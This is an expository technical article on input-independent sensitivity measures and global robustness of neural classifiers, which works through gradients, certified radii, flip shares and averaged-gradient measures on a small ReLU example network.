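# Input-independent sensitivity measures for the global robustness of neural classifiers

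## Local sensitivity, certified robustness and model-level sensitivity

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. An input-independent sensitivity measure, or model-level measure, describes how strongly a trained classifier responds to each feature of its input over a whole set of inputs. Most tools study this response at one input at a time. A gradient gives the effect of very small changes to one input, and a robustness certificate proves that no change up to a given size alters the class of one input. Someone who has to approve a classifier for an aircraft or a medical device also needs to know how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried, and this requires statements about the model as a whole.

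The idea comes from both sensitivity analysis and formal verification. Zurada and colleagues, and later Yeh and Cheng (2010), summarised a neural network by averaging its squared derivatives over a dataset, a measure that the *NeuralSens* (2020) software package still computes. *A Scatter-Based Prototype Framework and Multi-Class Extension of Support Vector Machines* applies the related "sensitivity map" to an older family of classifiers to show the relative importance of features under a distribution of inputs. Formal verification addresses the same question through proof. Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, posed global robustness as a comparison between two copies of one network, and current verifiers such as the one in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still analyse several runs of a network together.

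### Scores, margins and gradients

A feature is one coordinate of the input, or a named group of coordinates that change together, such as the three colour values of a pixel. The network computes a score (often called a logit) for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function can turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

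The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. Suppose a network computes 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.5 for "horse". The class is "cat", the margin is 0.3, and a change to the photograph alters the class only if it closes that gap. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) formulates the verification problem using the differences between the original class's score and the score of every class. A two-class model can use a single score and a threshold, and the margin is then the distance between the score and the threshold.

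The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone moves by a tiny amount, so the gradient measures local sensitivity. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, explain their verifier on a network small enough to work through by hand:

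f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1.

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. On this unit square x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first hidden unit always passes its input on. The unit that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) is active only where x1 exceeds x2. The network therefore consists of two linear pieces:

- f = 2·x1 where x1 > x2, with gradient (2, 0);
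- f = x1 + x2 where x1 ≤ x2, with gradient (1, 1).

The chain rule gives the same gradients, and *Accurately decoding visual information from fMRI data* gives the formula for networks of this shape. The derivative with respect to a feature is a sum over the hidden units, where each term is the product of the weight from the feature to the unit, the slope of the unit's activation and the weight from the unit to the output. (The general formula also has a factor for the slope of the output unit, which is 1 here.) Where x1 > x2, both units have slope 1, so the derivative is 1 + 1 = 2 for x1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for x2. Where x1 < x2, the second unit has slope 0, so the derivative is 1 for each feature. The function has a kink and no gradient on the diagonal x1 = x2, but the diagonal has no area, so it does not affect an average over the square.

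The network uses x2 in that region, but the gradient with respect to x2 is zero because the feature's contributions through the two hidden units cancel. Across the diagonal, they no longer cancel. The gradient is (2, 0) at (0.61, 0.59) and (1, 1) at (0.59, 0.61), although these inputs differ by only 0.02 in each feature and their scores are 1.22 and 1.20. An analyst who looked only at the first input would call x2 irrelevant, while one who looked only at the second would rank it level with x1. Testing larger changes at a single input can mislead in the same way. At (0.8, 0.2), the score is 1.6. Raising x2 to 0.8 leaves the score unchanged, as the gradient there suggests, but raising x2 to 1 increases it to 1.8.

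With a threshold of 1, f becomes a two-class classifier that labels an input "positive" if its score is 1 or more and "negative" if it is lower. The decision boundary, where the class changes, runs from the bottom edge up x1 = 0.5 to the centre of the square and then diagonally to the top left corner.

### Local robustness and the certified radius

A classifier is locally robust at an input x, with tolerance ε, if it assigns the same class to x and to every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Whether a classifier is robust at x depends on the distance used. Here, ‖x′ − x‖ is the largest change in any single feature, called the max norm or ℓ∞ norm. A certificate is a proof of local robustness at x, and the certified radius is the size of change that the proof covers.

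The earlier input (0.8, 0.2) has score 1.6 and margin 0.6. A change of size r can lower the score by at most 2r, so the class stays positive up to r = 0.3. At (0.4, 0.9) the score is 1.3, and the same calculation gives a radius of 0.15. At (0.51, 0.2), which is still in the positive class, the radius is only 0.01. A large radius at one input therefore does not guarantee a large radius at another.

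Each of these radii is half the margin, because an input change of size r moves this score by at most 2r anywhere on the square. The factor 2, which bounds the ratio of output change to input change, is a Lipschitz constant. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train classifiers so that one such constant, computed in advance, can be used to certify new inputs with almost no extra computation. A constant fitted to the neighbourhood of a particular input can be smaller, and so certify more, but the user has to recompute it for each input.

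The exact radius is hard to find for a network of realistic size. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish three quantities around one input: the exact radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class; a certified lower bound, within which a proof rules out such perturbations; and an upper bound, which is the size of a class-changing perturbation found by an attack. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers aim for exact answers but take exponential time, while incomplete verifiers lose so much precision on deep networks that they often fail to prove robustness.

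The survey's formal condition for the upper bound is too strong. As Wang and colleagues write it, every perturbation at least as large as the upper bound must change the class, whereas an attack shows only that some perturbation of that size does. In the small network, lowering x1 from (0.8, 0.2) by slightly more than 0.3 flips the decision. Raising x2 by 0.6, a change about twice as large, affects neither the score nor the class, and no value of x2 can flip the decision while x1 stays at 0.8. The radius of 0.3 reflects only the weakest direction and doesn't show which of the two features is responsible, so identifying that feature requires a measure for each one.

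The network analysed in a proof also differs from the program in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes the "theoretical" neural network, a function over the real numbers, from the deployed one, which computes with floating-point numbers and so rounds. This difference is a technicality when f is studied mathematically, but rounding error can invalidate a certificate whose radius is tight.

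### Why strict global robustness fails

The obvious way to extend local robustness to a whole model is to demand it everywhere. A classifier is strictly globally robust on an input domain, with tolerance ε, if

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(x) = class(x′), for every pair x, x′ in the domain.

The statement now concerns pairs of inputs, neither of which is fixed beforehand. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) classify it as a 2-safety property, meaning that a counterexample consists of two runs of the network. They check it by joining the network to a copy of itself and reasoning about both runs at once.

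No classifier with more than one class can have the property on a connected domain, one that forms a single piece. If inputs a and b belong to different classes, connectedness guarantees a walk from a to b through the domain in steps no longer than ε. The class must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample. A smaller ε only means more steps. For f with threshold 1, the pair (0.5, 0.2) and (0.499, 0.2) is a counterexample because the scores, 1 and 0.998, are on opposite sides of the threshold.

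In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove the same result for real-valued features and illustrate it with a one-feature classifier. They trained a linear model on five points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The learned rule switches class at about 0.69459. Tests at the five training points find no failure for any ε below about 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the switch, but a test at the switch fails for every positive ε.

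From this they conclude that any classifier a tool has declared locally robust is certain not to be locally robust, which goes too far. A certificate at 0.7 with radius 0.005 remains true after somebody finds the failure at 0.69459, because it never covered that point. Their example does show that successful checks at sampled inputs don't establish the robustness of the model, and they report that evaluations of verification tools, including the annual competition VNN-COMP, rely on such samples.

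The argument depends on the input domain being connected. If every feature is categorical, any two distinct inputs are at least one step apart, so a tolerance smaller than a step makes the property trivially true. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that the negative result holds again once ε allows one feature to change. Some verifiers for fairness, a related property, split the domain along its categorical features and compare only inputs within the same part. As Athavale and colleagues objected in 2024, a classifier can then pass only if changing the continuous features alone never changes its class, which rules out most classifiers whose robustness anyone would want to check.

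A usable global robustness property has to make allowance for inputs near the decision boundary, either by letting the classifier abstain there, as Leino and colleagues do, or by exempting low-confidence inputs, as Athavale and colleagues do. The share of the domain affected depends on ε. For f, 28% of the unit square lies within 0.1 of the boundary (by integration), while strict global robustness at ε = 0.1 would require that share to be zero.

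### Average and worst-case sensitivity

A model-level sensitivity measure avoids the boundary problem by replacing the yes-or-no question with a number for each feature, which summarises the feature's effect across a domain or distribution of inputs. This number can be defined without reference to classes, and it exists for every reasonably smooth score, wherever the decision boundary lies.

| | What it is about | What it guarantees | What it costs |
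|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient | One input and vanishingly small changes | The rate of change at that input; nothing for other inputs or larger changes | One backward pass through the network |
| Local certificate | One input and all changes up to a radius | The same class throughout the radius | One division with a Lipschitz constant in hand; up to exponential time for an exact answer |
| Model-level measure | A whole input domain or distribution | For an average, the typical effect only; for a proven worst-case bound, a limit at every input in the domain | For an average, one gradient per sampled input; for a bound, a proof over the entire domain |

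The last row covers both average and worst-case sensitivity. Average sensitivity is the mean effect of a feature over inputs. Worst-case sensitivity is the feature's largest effect anywhere in the domain, or a proven upper bound on it. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, f has gradient (2, 0) at half of them and (1, 1) at the other half. The average size of the derivative is then 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, while the worst-case values are 2 and 1. Both measures are larger for x1, by a factor of three on average and two in the worst case.

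The average and worst-case measures can lead to different conclusions when the inputs are unevenly spread. If 99 inputs in 100 have x1 > x2, the average sensitivity to x2 falls to 0.01, and an engineer might reasonably consider removing the feature. But its worst-case sensitivity is still 1, and on one input in 100 the score responds to x2 as strongly as it does to x1 on the others. The worst-case measure can also mislead, by overstating a feature's importance. If x1 is a person's total income and x2 is the part that comes from wages, x2 can never exceed x1. The worst-case value of 1, computed over the whole square, then comes from inputs that no real applicant could have.

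An average also gives weak protection against an adversary, who looks for the rare bad input. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) measures robustness as an average. For a given class, it estimates the probability that an input and a random neighbour within ε get scores for that class less than δ apart. Levy and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using a hundred images per class, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.07. The estimates ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and each class took under 21 minutes to compute.

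Levy and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of significant differences between categories. The evidence is weak because the best and worst categories differ by 0.39 percentage points, while the statistical tolerance was set at 5%. They also restricted the airplane images to one type of aircraft that appears in the training data, and expected a high score for that reason. Even without these problems, the estimate would not establish whether a harmful neighbour exists, since random sampling can easily miss a perturbation that an attack would find.

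### Competing definitions of global robustness

None of this vocabulary is standard. Wang and colleagues state that global robustness has no agreed definition and list several that researchers use. The definitions are incompatible in a strong sense, because one network can satisfy some of them and violate others. Here is how f fares, with threshold 1, the max norm and, where a distribution matters, inputs spread evenly over the square:

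- Every pair of inputs within ε must have the same class. This is the strict form, and f fails it for every positive ε.
- Every pair within ε must have scores that differ by less than δ. Levy and colleagues give this definition before they turn to probabilities, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* also uses an (ε, δ) condition. At ε = 0.1, f passes for any δ above 0.2.
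- Global robustness is the average radius over a set of inputs, as Ruan and colleagues propose. The exact average for f is 5/24, or about 0.21.
- Global robustness depends on how often the radius falls at or below a given size, which Bastani and colleagues call the adversarial frequency. At size 0.1 this is the 28% computed above.
- A certificate is global if it holds for a given output whatever input produced it, which is the sense in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). For f, every input with score 1.6 is robust up to 0.3.

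The conflict between the class-based and score-based forms causes the most confusion. Two inputs with scores 1 and 0.998 satisfy any sensible limit on score change and still get different classes. Izza and Marques-Silva criticize the score-based form for this and consider it uninteresting for classifiers. Their objection is fair if people use only the class. It is weaker for a measure of sensitivity, where the change in score is the quantity of interest and a small change should count as small whether or not it crosses a threshold.

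Each group also treats its own definition as the usual one. Levy and colleagues describe the average-radius definition as a departure from "common definitions", by which they mean the score-based form, while Izza and Marques-Silva cite several earlier papers for the class-based form. The symbols differ too. Levy and colleagues use ε for the size of the input change, whereas the survey by Wang and colleagues uses δ for the input change and ε for the tolerated change in the output. A reader who carries a threshold from one paper to another without checking may swap the two quantities.

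## Choosing the output, the input domain and the size of change

The value of a model-level measure depends on the output, input domain, units, size of change and classes chosen before computing it. Even in the small network f, some of these choices reverse the ranking of x1 and x2, and others change the gap between their measured sensitivities.

### Score, margin, probability or loss

A class score is the easiest output to differentiate, but the score of one class means little on its own because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every score therefore adds the gradient of g to every score's gradient without changing the probabilities, the loss or the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single score can take any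 form without a change in the classifier. Suppose a classifier has two class scores, f and a constant 1.5, and we add 3·x2 to both. Where x1 > x2, the gradient of the first score changes from (2, 0) to (2, 3). Now x2 seems to matter more than x1, although every input keeps the same class and probability.

The margin between the two scores avoids this problem because g cancels in the subtraction. Probabilities avoid it too, but they saturate. The derivative of a class's probability p with respect to that class's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), inputs at distances d and 10d from the decision boundary become indistinguishable by softmax output once confidence is high enough.

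To see the effect on a sensitivity measure, take a two-class model with margin 10·(f − 1), which makes the same decisions as f with threshold 1:

| Input | Margin | Probability | Derivative of margin in x1 | Derivative of probability in x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.2) | 1 | 0.73 | 20 | 3.9 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 8 | 0.9997 | 20 | 0.0067 |

The margin is equally sensitive at both inputs, but in an average of probability gradients the first input contributes almost 600 times as much as the second. Rounding can remove the second input's contribution. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) points out that with limited decimal precision, the softmax output stays the same while the score keeps rising. In 32-bit arithmetic, this can happen once the margin reaches about 17.

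Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. One of their reasons is that a feature that raises all scores equally doesn't affect the class but can have a large score gradient. This is a good argument against using a single score, but not against using the margin. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, so at any one input both rank the features the same way. They differ in how much weight each input gets in the average.

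With more than two classes, the probability gradient is a mixture of margins. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a formula for image heatmaps that also holds for the gradients themselves:

∇p_c = p_c · Σ p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k), summed over all classes k other than c,

where z stands for a score. For the photograph with scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.5 for "horse", the gap between cat and dog gets 27 times the weight of the gap between cat and horse. That is sensible if the likeliest confusion is the one of interest, and unhelpful if a rare confusion with "horse" would be the costly one.

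The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class, and its gradient is −∇p/p. Like the gradient of p, this gradient is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct. When a two-class model is confident and wrong, the loss gradient is nearly as large as the gradient of the margin. An average of loss gradients therefore mostly reflects the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It is useful for finding which features drive the errors, but it requires labelled data.

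Published results often don't make clear which output was used. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that current attribution methods, which assign importance to features at one input, don't clearly distinguish between explaining scores and explaining probabilities. In its tests, the performance of gradient-based methods varied significantly depending on which of the two was explained.

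### The decision itself

If the user acts only on the predicted class, the class is the output that matters. It has no useful derivative because it is constant on each side of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary, so a measure of its sensitivity has to use input changes of finite size. A simple measure is the flip share, the share of inputs for which shifting one feature by up to a given amount can change the class.

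Suppose f assigns class 1 when its score exceeds 1.5, inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square, and each input can shift by up to 0.1 as long as it stays inside the square. The decision boundary runs vertically from (0.75, 0) to (0.75, 0.75) and then diagonally to (0.5, 1).

- Shifting x1: for every value of x2, the boundary lies at some x1 between 0.5 and 0.75. The inputs within 0.1 of it on either side form a strip of width 0.2, so 20% of inputs can flip.
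- Shifting x2: if x1 is above 0.75 the class is always 1, and if x1 is below 0.5 it is never 1, whatever x2 does. Only the quarter of inputs in between can flip. There the strip below the boundary has width 0.1 and area 0.025. The strip above has area 0.02, because the top edge of the square cuts it off near x1 = 0.5. The total is 4.5%.

Moving the threshold changes these shares without touching the score function:

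| Threshold | Flips through x1 | Flips through x2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 19.5% | 9.5% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 5% | 1.9 |

The average sizes of the score's derivatives are 1.5 and 0.5 in all three cases, a ratio of 3. Score sensitivity therefore doesn't determine decision sensitivity. The score average includes slopes everywhere, while the flip share depends on where the boundary is and how many inputs lie near it. An engineer who moves the threshold of a deployed classifier has to recompute the flip shares.

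Saturation helps here. If the softmax is very steep, the probability rises from almost 0 to almost 1 wherever a line through the square crosses the boundary. With threshold 1.5, every horizontal line and a quarter of the vertical lines cross it, so the average probability derivatives approach 1 and 0.25 respectively. Multiplying these by the strip width of 0.2 gives 20% and 5%, close to the true flip shares. The average is hard to estimate by sampling, because nearly all of it comes from the few inputs close to the boundary.

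### The input domain

Researchers usually average sensitivity over test data. For example, *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues, 2014) computes each feature's mean squared derivative on the test set. These inputs are realistic, but a finite set can miss rare cases, and the result describes only the population the data came from.

A generative model, which is trained to produce new examples that resemble the data, can supply many more inputs than a validation set, and these can still be representative. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow, 2019) proposes defining global robustness over the outputs of such a model. The measure then inherits the model's mistakes, and any kind of input that the model never produces doesn't affect the result.

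The third option is a full box, which admits every combination of allowed feature values. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use a full box for images and accept that it includes meaningless noise, because the meaningful images generally have no formal description. A guarantee over the box also covers every meaningful input inside it. However, impossible inputs also count towards both the average and the worst case. In the earlier example of wages and total income, x2 has no effect on any real applicant's score, yet its average sensitivity over the full square is 0.5.

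Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared the two approaches by asking how confident a classifier must be before a given perturbation can no longer change the class it predicts. Their verifier's lower bound on that confidence was 9.2 times as high as the one from sampling a dataset. Some of the gap may come from real inputs that the dataset lacks and some from noise, so it is hard to say how worrying the gap is.

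The changed input must also belong to the domain. Athavale and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that if an encoding restricts only the original input to the unit interval and allows shifts of 0.1, the changed input can range from −0.1 to 1.1, which can produce counterexamples outside the domain. In the flip-share example with threshold 1.5, letting x2 rise above 1 increases its share from 4.5% to 5%.

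A domain restricted by confidence can also be empty. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searches for the lowest confidence above which a classifier is globally robust. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, no valid input reached the reported confidence at the larger tolerances, so the guarantee was true but covered no valid inputs.

### Units and realistic error

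A derivative depends on the feature's unit. If x1 is recorded in a unit ten times smaller, its values run from 0 to 10 and the derivative with respect to x1 shrinks by a factor of 10. The average sensitivities of f become 0.15 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, which reverses the ranking. The squared derivative with respect to x1 shrinks by a factor of 100.

The common remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Only the division affects sensitivity. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that a network can absorb a constant shift of the inputs in its first-layer biases, leaving the gradient unchanged. Multiplying each raw derivative by the feature's standard deviation converts an existing result to standardised units. If the network already receives standardised inputs, its gradients need no conversion.

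Standardising shows how much the output varies when features vary as they do across the data. This can be the wrong scale for robustness to measurement error. A patient's age varies widely between patients, but the hospital knows it almost exactly, while a blood value may vary less and have a large error. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's realistic error range accounts for this difference. If x1 is accurate to within 0.02 and x2 to within 0.1, the average sensitivities of f become 0.03 for x1 and 0.05 for x2, so the less accurate feature ranks higher. Athavale and colleagues allow for this in their 2024 definition of global robustness by giving each feature its own tolerance.

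### Size of change and categorical features

The size of the change also determines how many inputs a feature can affect. A tiny change in x2 affects the score of f at half of the inputs, a change of up to 0.1 can affect it at about 60%, and a change of up to 0.5 can affect it at 87.5%. The size should therefore be based on the application, for example on a sensor's tolerance or how much an attacker could plausibly alter.

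A small change to a categorical feature, such as a type of housing or a yes-or-no answer, has no meaning. Suppose x2 in the small network is an answer coded as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", and x1 is still evenly spread. Switching the answer from "no" to "yes" raises the score by 1 − x1, or 0.5 on average, and with threshold 1.5 it changes the class of a quarter of the applicants who answered "no". The derivative with respect to x2 at x2 = 0 would suggest that the answer is irrelevant, because it is 0 for every positive x1.

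Numbering three categories 1, 2 and 3 also causes problems, because it imposes an order and makes the first and third seem further apart than neighbours. One-hot coding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column, avoids the order, but a valid change then has to turn one column off and another on. The columns of one categorical variable should therefore form a single feature, and the measure should compare whole categories.

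Athavale and colleagues define the distance between two categories as 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. A tolerance of 0.5 holds the category fixed, while a tolerance of 1 lets it change. The same distance can be used to require that a sensitive attribute such as gender differ while the other categories stay fixed, which turns the robustness question into a fairness question. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* holds categories fixed, converts each numerical feature into a series of binary values, and lets a limited number of them flip. How much the numerical feature itself changes depends on how the conversion divides its range.

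### One class or all classes

A measure can describe one class, a pair of classes or the whole classifier. Koyamada and colleagues compute a separate map for each handwritten digit, using the logarithm of the digit's probability as the output. This output barely changes with the input when the probability is near 1, so images that the network confidently recognises as a 9 contribute almost nothing to the map for 9. The map mostly describes what would make other digits look more like a 9.

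They also restrict the average to images from two classes, which can reveal features that an average over all classes hides. On artificial digits, a pixel pattern that ranked only third for the digit 9 overall had more effect than the top-ranked pattern when the average covered only 4s and 9s. This pattern was strongest along the top edge, which is enough to tell the two digits apart.

If the output is the classifier's decision, the designer must choose which changes of class count. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen distinguish untargeted robustness, which forbids any change, from targeted robustness, which forbids a change to one particular class. A designer might tolerate a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck. Athavale and colleagues also consider the confidence of the new answer. If an image changes from "dog" at 95% to "cat" at 60%, the change is a failure under their asymmetric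 definition with a threshold of 80%, but not under their symmetric one. Disregarding the change is reasonable only if the system rejects answers below 80% or passes them to a person.

### A specification to fill in

The right-hand column is filled in for the flip-share example, where the result was 20% for x1 and 4.5% for x2.

| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question that the number should answer | Which feature's measurement error can change more decisions? |
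| Output | Score, margin, probability, loss or decision, with any threshold | Decision; class 1 if f > 1.5 |
| Classes | One class, a pair or all; which changes count | Both classes; any change counts |
| Input domain | Dataset, fitted distribution or box; whether changed inputs must stay inside | Unit square, evenly spread; must stay inside |
| Features and units | Single coordinates or groups; raw, standardised or error-range units | x1 and x2 separately; raw units |
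| Size of change | Vanishingly small, or a limit for each feature | Up to 0.1 for each |
| Categorical features | Held fixed, or which switches to allow | None |
| Summary | Average (of absolute or squared values, since signed ones can cancel), share or worst case | Share of inputs that can flip |

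## Averaging gradients over many inputs

The model-level measure that takes the least computation is an average of gradients. After fixing the output, the input domain and the units, an analyst computes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature at many inputs, then summarises the results for each feature. The output must be a score, margin, probability or loss, because the predicted class has no useful derivative.

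### The procedure

1. Draw N inputs from the chosen domain, for example N test images or N random points in a box.
2. Run each input through the trained network and backpropagate the chosen output to the input. Training uses the same algorithm to find the effect of each weight. Here the weights stay fixed and the result is a gradient with one entry per feature.
3. For each feature, average the N derivatives, their absolute values or their squares.
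4. Convert the averages to common units. If only the ranking matters, divide each one by the total over all features.
5. Draw N of the stored gradients at random with replacement and repeat steps 3 and 4. Do this several hundred times and use the spread of the results as an error bar. This resampling method is the bootstrap.

Backpropagation makes the method efficient. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) state in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that computing all the derivatives this way takes at most four to six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, regardless of the number of features. Estimating them by perturbing one feature at a time would take 785 evaluations for each 784-pixel image.

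In step 2, the network should be in evaluation mode, because batch normalisation in training mode makes each example's output depend on the others in its batch. Collecting the gradients in a separate pass after training ensures that they all come from the final classifier. They can also be collected during training, as *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) does with an add-on to the training loop, but the weights keep changing, so the average then mixes gradients from many earlier versions of the classifier.

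For the small network f on the unit square, the squared derivative with respect to x1 is 4 at half of the inputs and 1 at the other half, so its mean is 2.5 and the square root of the mean is 1.58. For x2, the squared derivative is 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a root of 0.71. With 100 random inputs, the error bars on these roots (two standard errors) are about 0.09 for x1 and 0.07 for x2, so 100 inputs are enough to rank x1 above x2.

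The bootstrap measures only the variation that comes from the choice of inputs, which is enough for judging one trained classifier. A claim about what classifiers learn from a dataset also has to hold when the classifier is retrained. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, tested this by splitting six volunteers into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. For each split, they trained one classifier on each group's brain scans and correlated the two sensitivity maps. They split by volunteer rather than by scan, which matters because scans of one brain resemble each other, and a bootstrap that treats them as independent gives error bars that are too narrow.

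### Signed, absolute and squared derivatives

Step 3 offers three averages for feature i, each taken over the sampled inputs:

- mean signed derivative: the average of ∂f/∂xi;
- mean absolute derivative: the average of |∂f/∂xi|;
- mean squared derivative: the average of (∂f/∂xi)², often reported as its square root, the root-mean-square derivative.

On the unit square, f never decreases in either feature, so the signed and absolute averages of its gradient are the same. They differ on the larger square from −1 to 1. Its diagonals cut it into four equal triangles, where the gradient is (2, 0) on the right, (1, 1) at the top, (1, −1) at the bottom and (0, 0) on the left.

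| Average derivative of f | Unit square: x1 | Unit square: x2 | Square from −1 to 1: x1 | Square from −1 to 1: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Root-mean-square | 1.58 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.71 |

The mean signed derivative of the score with respect to x2 is 0 on the larger square because the contributions from the top and bottom triangles cancel. An analyst who used only this average would discard x2, even though it affects the score at half of all inputs.

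Rasmussen and colleagues produced this cancellation deliberately. Their volunteers saw a flickering checkerboard on the left of a screen, on the right, on both sides or not at all. One classifier had to separate "left or right" from "both or none", which is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. More activity in the brain area that responds to the left side makes a "none" scan look like "left" but makes a "right" scan look like "both", so the same change pushes the two scans towards opposite classes. When they averaged signed derivatives, the maps from the two halves of the volunteers correlated at only 0.36. With squared derivatives, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.78.

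Squaring removes the sign of the derivatives, so the map no longer shows whether more activity makes a class more or less likely. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore also tried grouping scans with similar inputs and similar gradients, and averaging the signed derivatives within each group. The grouping recovered the hidden conditions almost perfectly. In one group, the "right" scans had an average weight of 0.99 and the "left" scans 0.004. The correlations rose to between 0.53 and 0.61, still below those of the squared maps. Grouping is a reasonable compromise if the direction of an effect matters.

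The signed average is also useful alongside the mean squared derivative, which equals the square of the signed average plus the variance, so the two together give the variance. *NeuralSens* reports the mean, the standard deviation and the mean squared sensitivity. In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023) interpret a standard deviation well above zero as a sign of a non-linear relationship between the feature and the output. A standard deviation above zero can also come from an interaction between features. For example, x1·x2 is linear in x1 for any fixed x2, but its derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which varies across inputs.

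The name "mean squared sensitivity" also needs checking against the formula, because Pizarroso and colleagues use it for a formula that includes a square root, while Koyamada and colleagues leave the root out.

### One quantity under several names

Researchers in brain imaging, finance and engineering have each proposed a measure based on the mean squared derivative. The measures differ in which output is differentiated, which inputs the average covers and how the result is used.

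In *The quantitative evaluation of functional neuroimaging experiments*, Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002) presented the sensitivity map as a general way to extract brain activation maps from statistical models. Rasmussen and colleagues describe the procedure as averaging the squared derivative of a class's log probability over the examples of that class, and then averaging over the classes. The log probability is the negative of the usual training loss, so the map averages squared loss gradients with equal weight for each class, and it mostly reflects the classifier's errors and uncertain cases.

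In the finance paper *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) take the root-mean-square derivative over the training data and rescale the results to add up to 100. For f on the unit square, the scores are 69 for x1 and 31 for x2. Rescaling makes the ranking easy to read but removes the overall level of sensitivity. A network that computes 10·f gets the same scores as f, although the same measurement error changes its output ten times as much. Comparing the robustness of two classifiers therefore requires the unscaled values.

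Sobol and Kucherenko's derivative-based global sensitivity measure, which Kucherenko and Iooss survey, is the mean squared derivative of the output with respect to a feature. It assumes that the features vary independently according to stated distributions, such as a uniform distribution over a box. The measure appeals to engineers mainly because a standard inequality uses it to give an upper bound on a feature's share of the output variance. Features such as total income and wages are not independent, so the inequality no longer applies to them, though the mean can still be computed over real applicants.

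A classifier with many classes produces one such average per class and feature, so getting a single score per feature requires combining the averages across classes. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, compute the root-mean-square derivative for each output and keep the largest. If this derivative is 1 for one class and 0 for three others, the feature's score is 1, whereas averaging the squares over the four classes would give 0.25. Taking the largest value is safer when one rare class is very important.

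| Measure | Output | Inputs | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kjems and colleagues | Log-probability of the true class | Examples of each class in turn | Average over classes |
| Horel and colleagues | Network output | Training data | Square root, rescaled to add up to 100 |
| Sobol and Kucherenko | Any differentiable output | Independent features with stated distributions | None |
| Sushil and colleagues | Each class output | Dataset | Square root, then the largest over classes |

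The final step affects how large the difference between inputs appears. From the same gradients of f, two analysts could both rank x1 first, but one could report that it is five times as important as x2 (2.5 against 0.5) and the other 2.2 times (69 against 31).

Horel and colleagues tested their score on data simulated from Y = cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2·X3 + X4 + X5/100 plus noise, where every feature follows a standard normal distribution. In a network trained on this data, X3 scored twice as high as X4, X1 and X2 had similar scores, and X5 scored almost zero. The formula's true root-mean-square derivatives for X1 to X5 are 0.66, 0.75, 2, 1 and 0.01, so the network's ranking is about right. A mean signed derivative would have missed the influence of X1, because the derivative of cos(X1) averages to exactly 0.

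They also trained a network to predict which credit-card customers would default, using 25,000 records with 23 features each. Four of the five features with the highest gradient scores were also in the top five according to LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each prediction. This agreement is mild evidence at best, because LIME isn't a ground truth. Computing the gradient scores took 0.5 seconds, compared with 6 hours for LIME.

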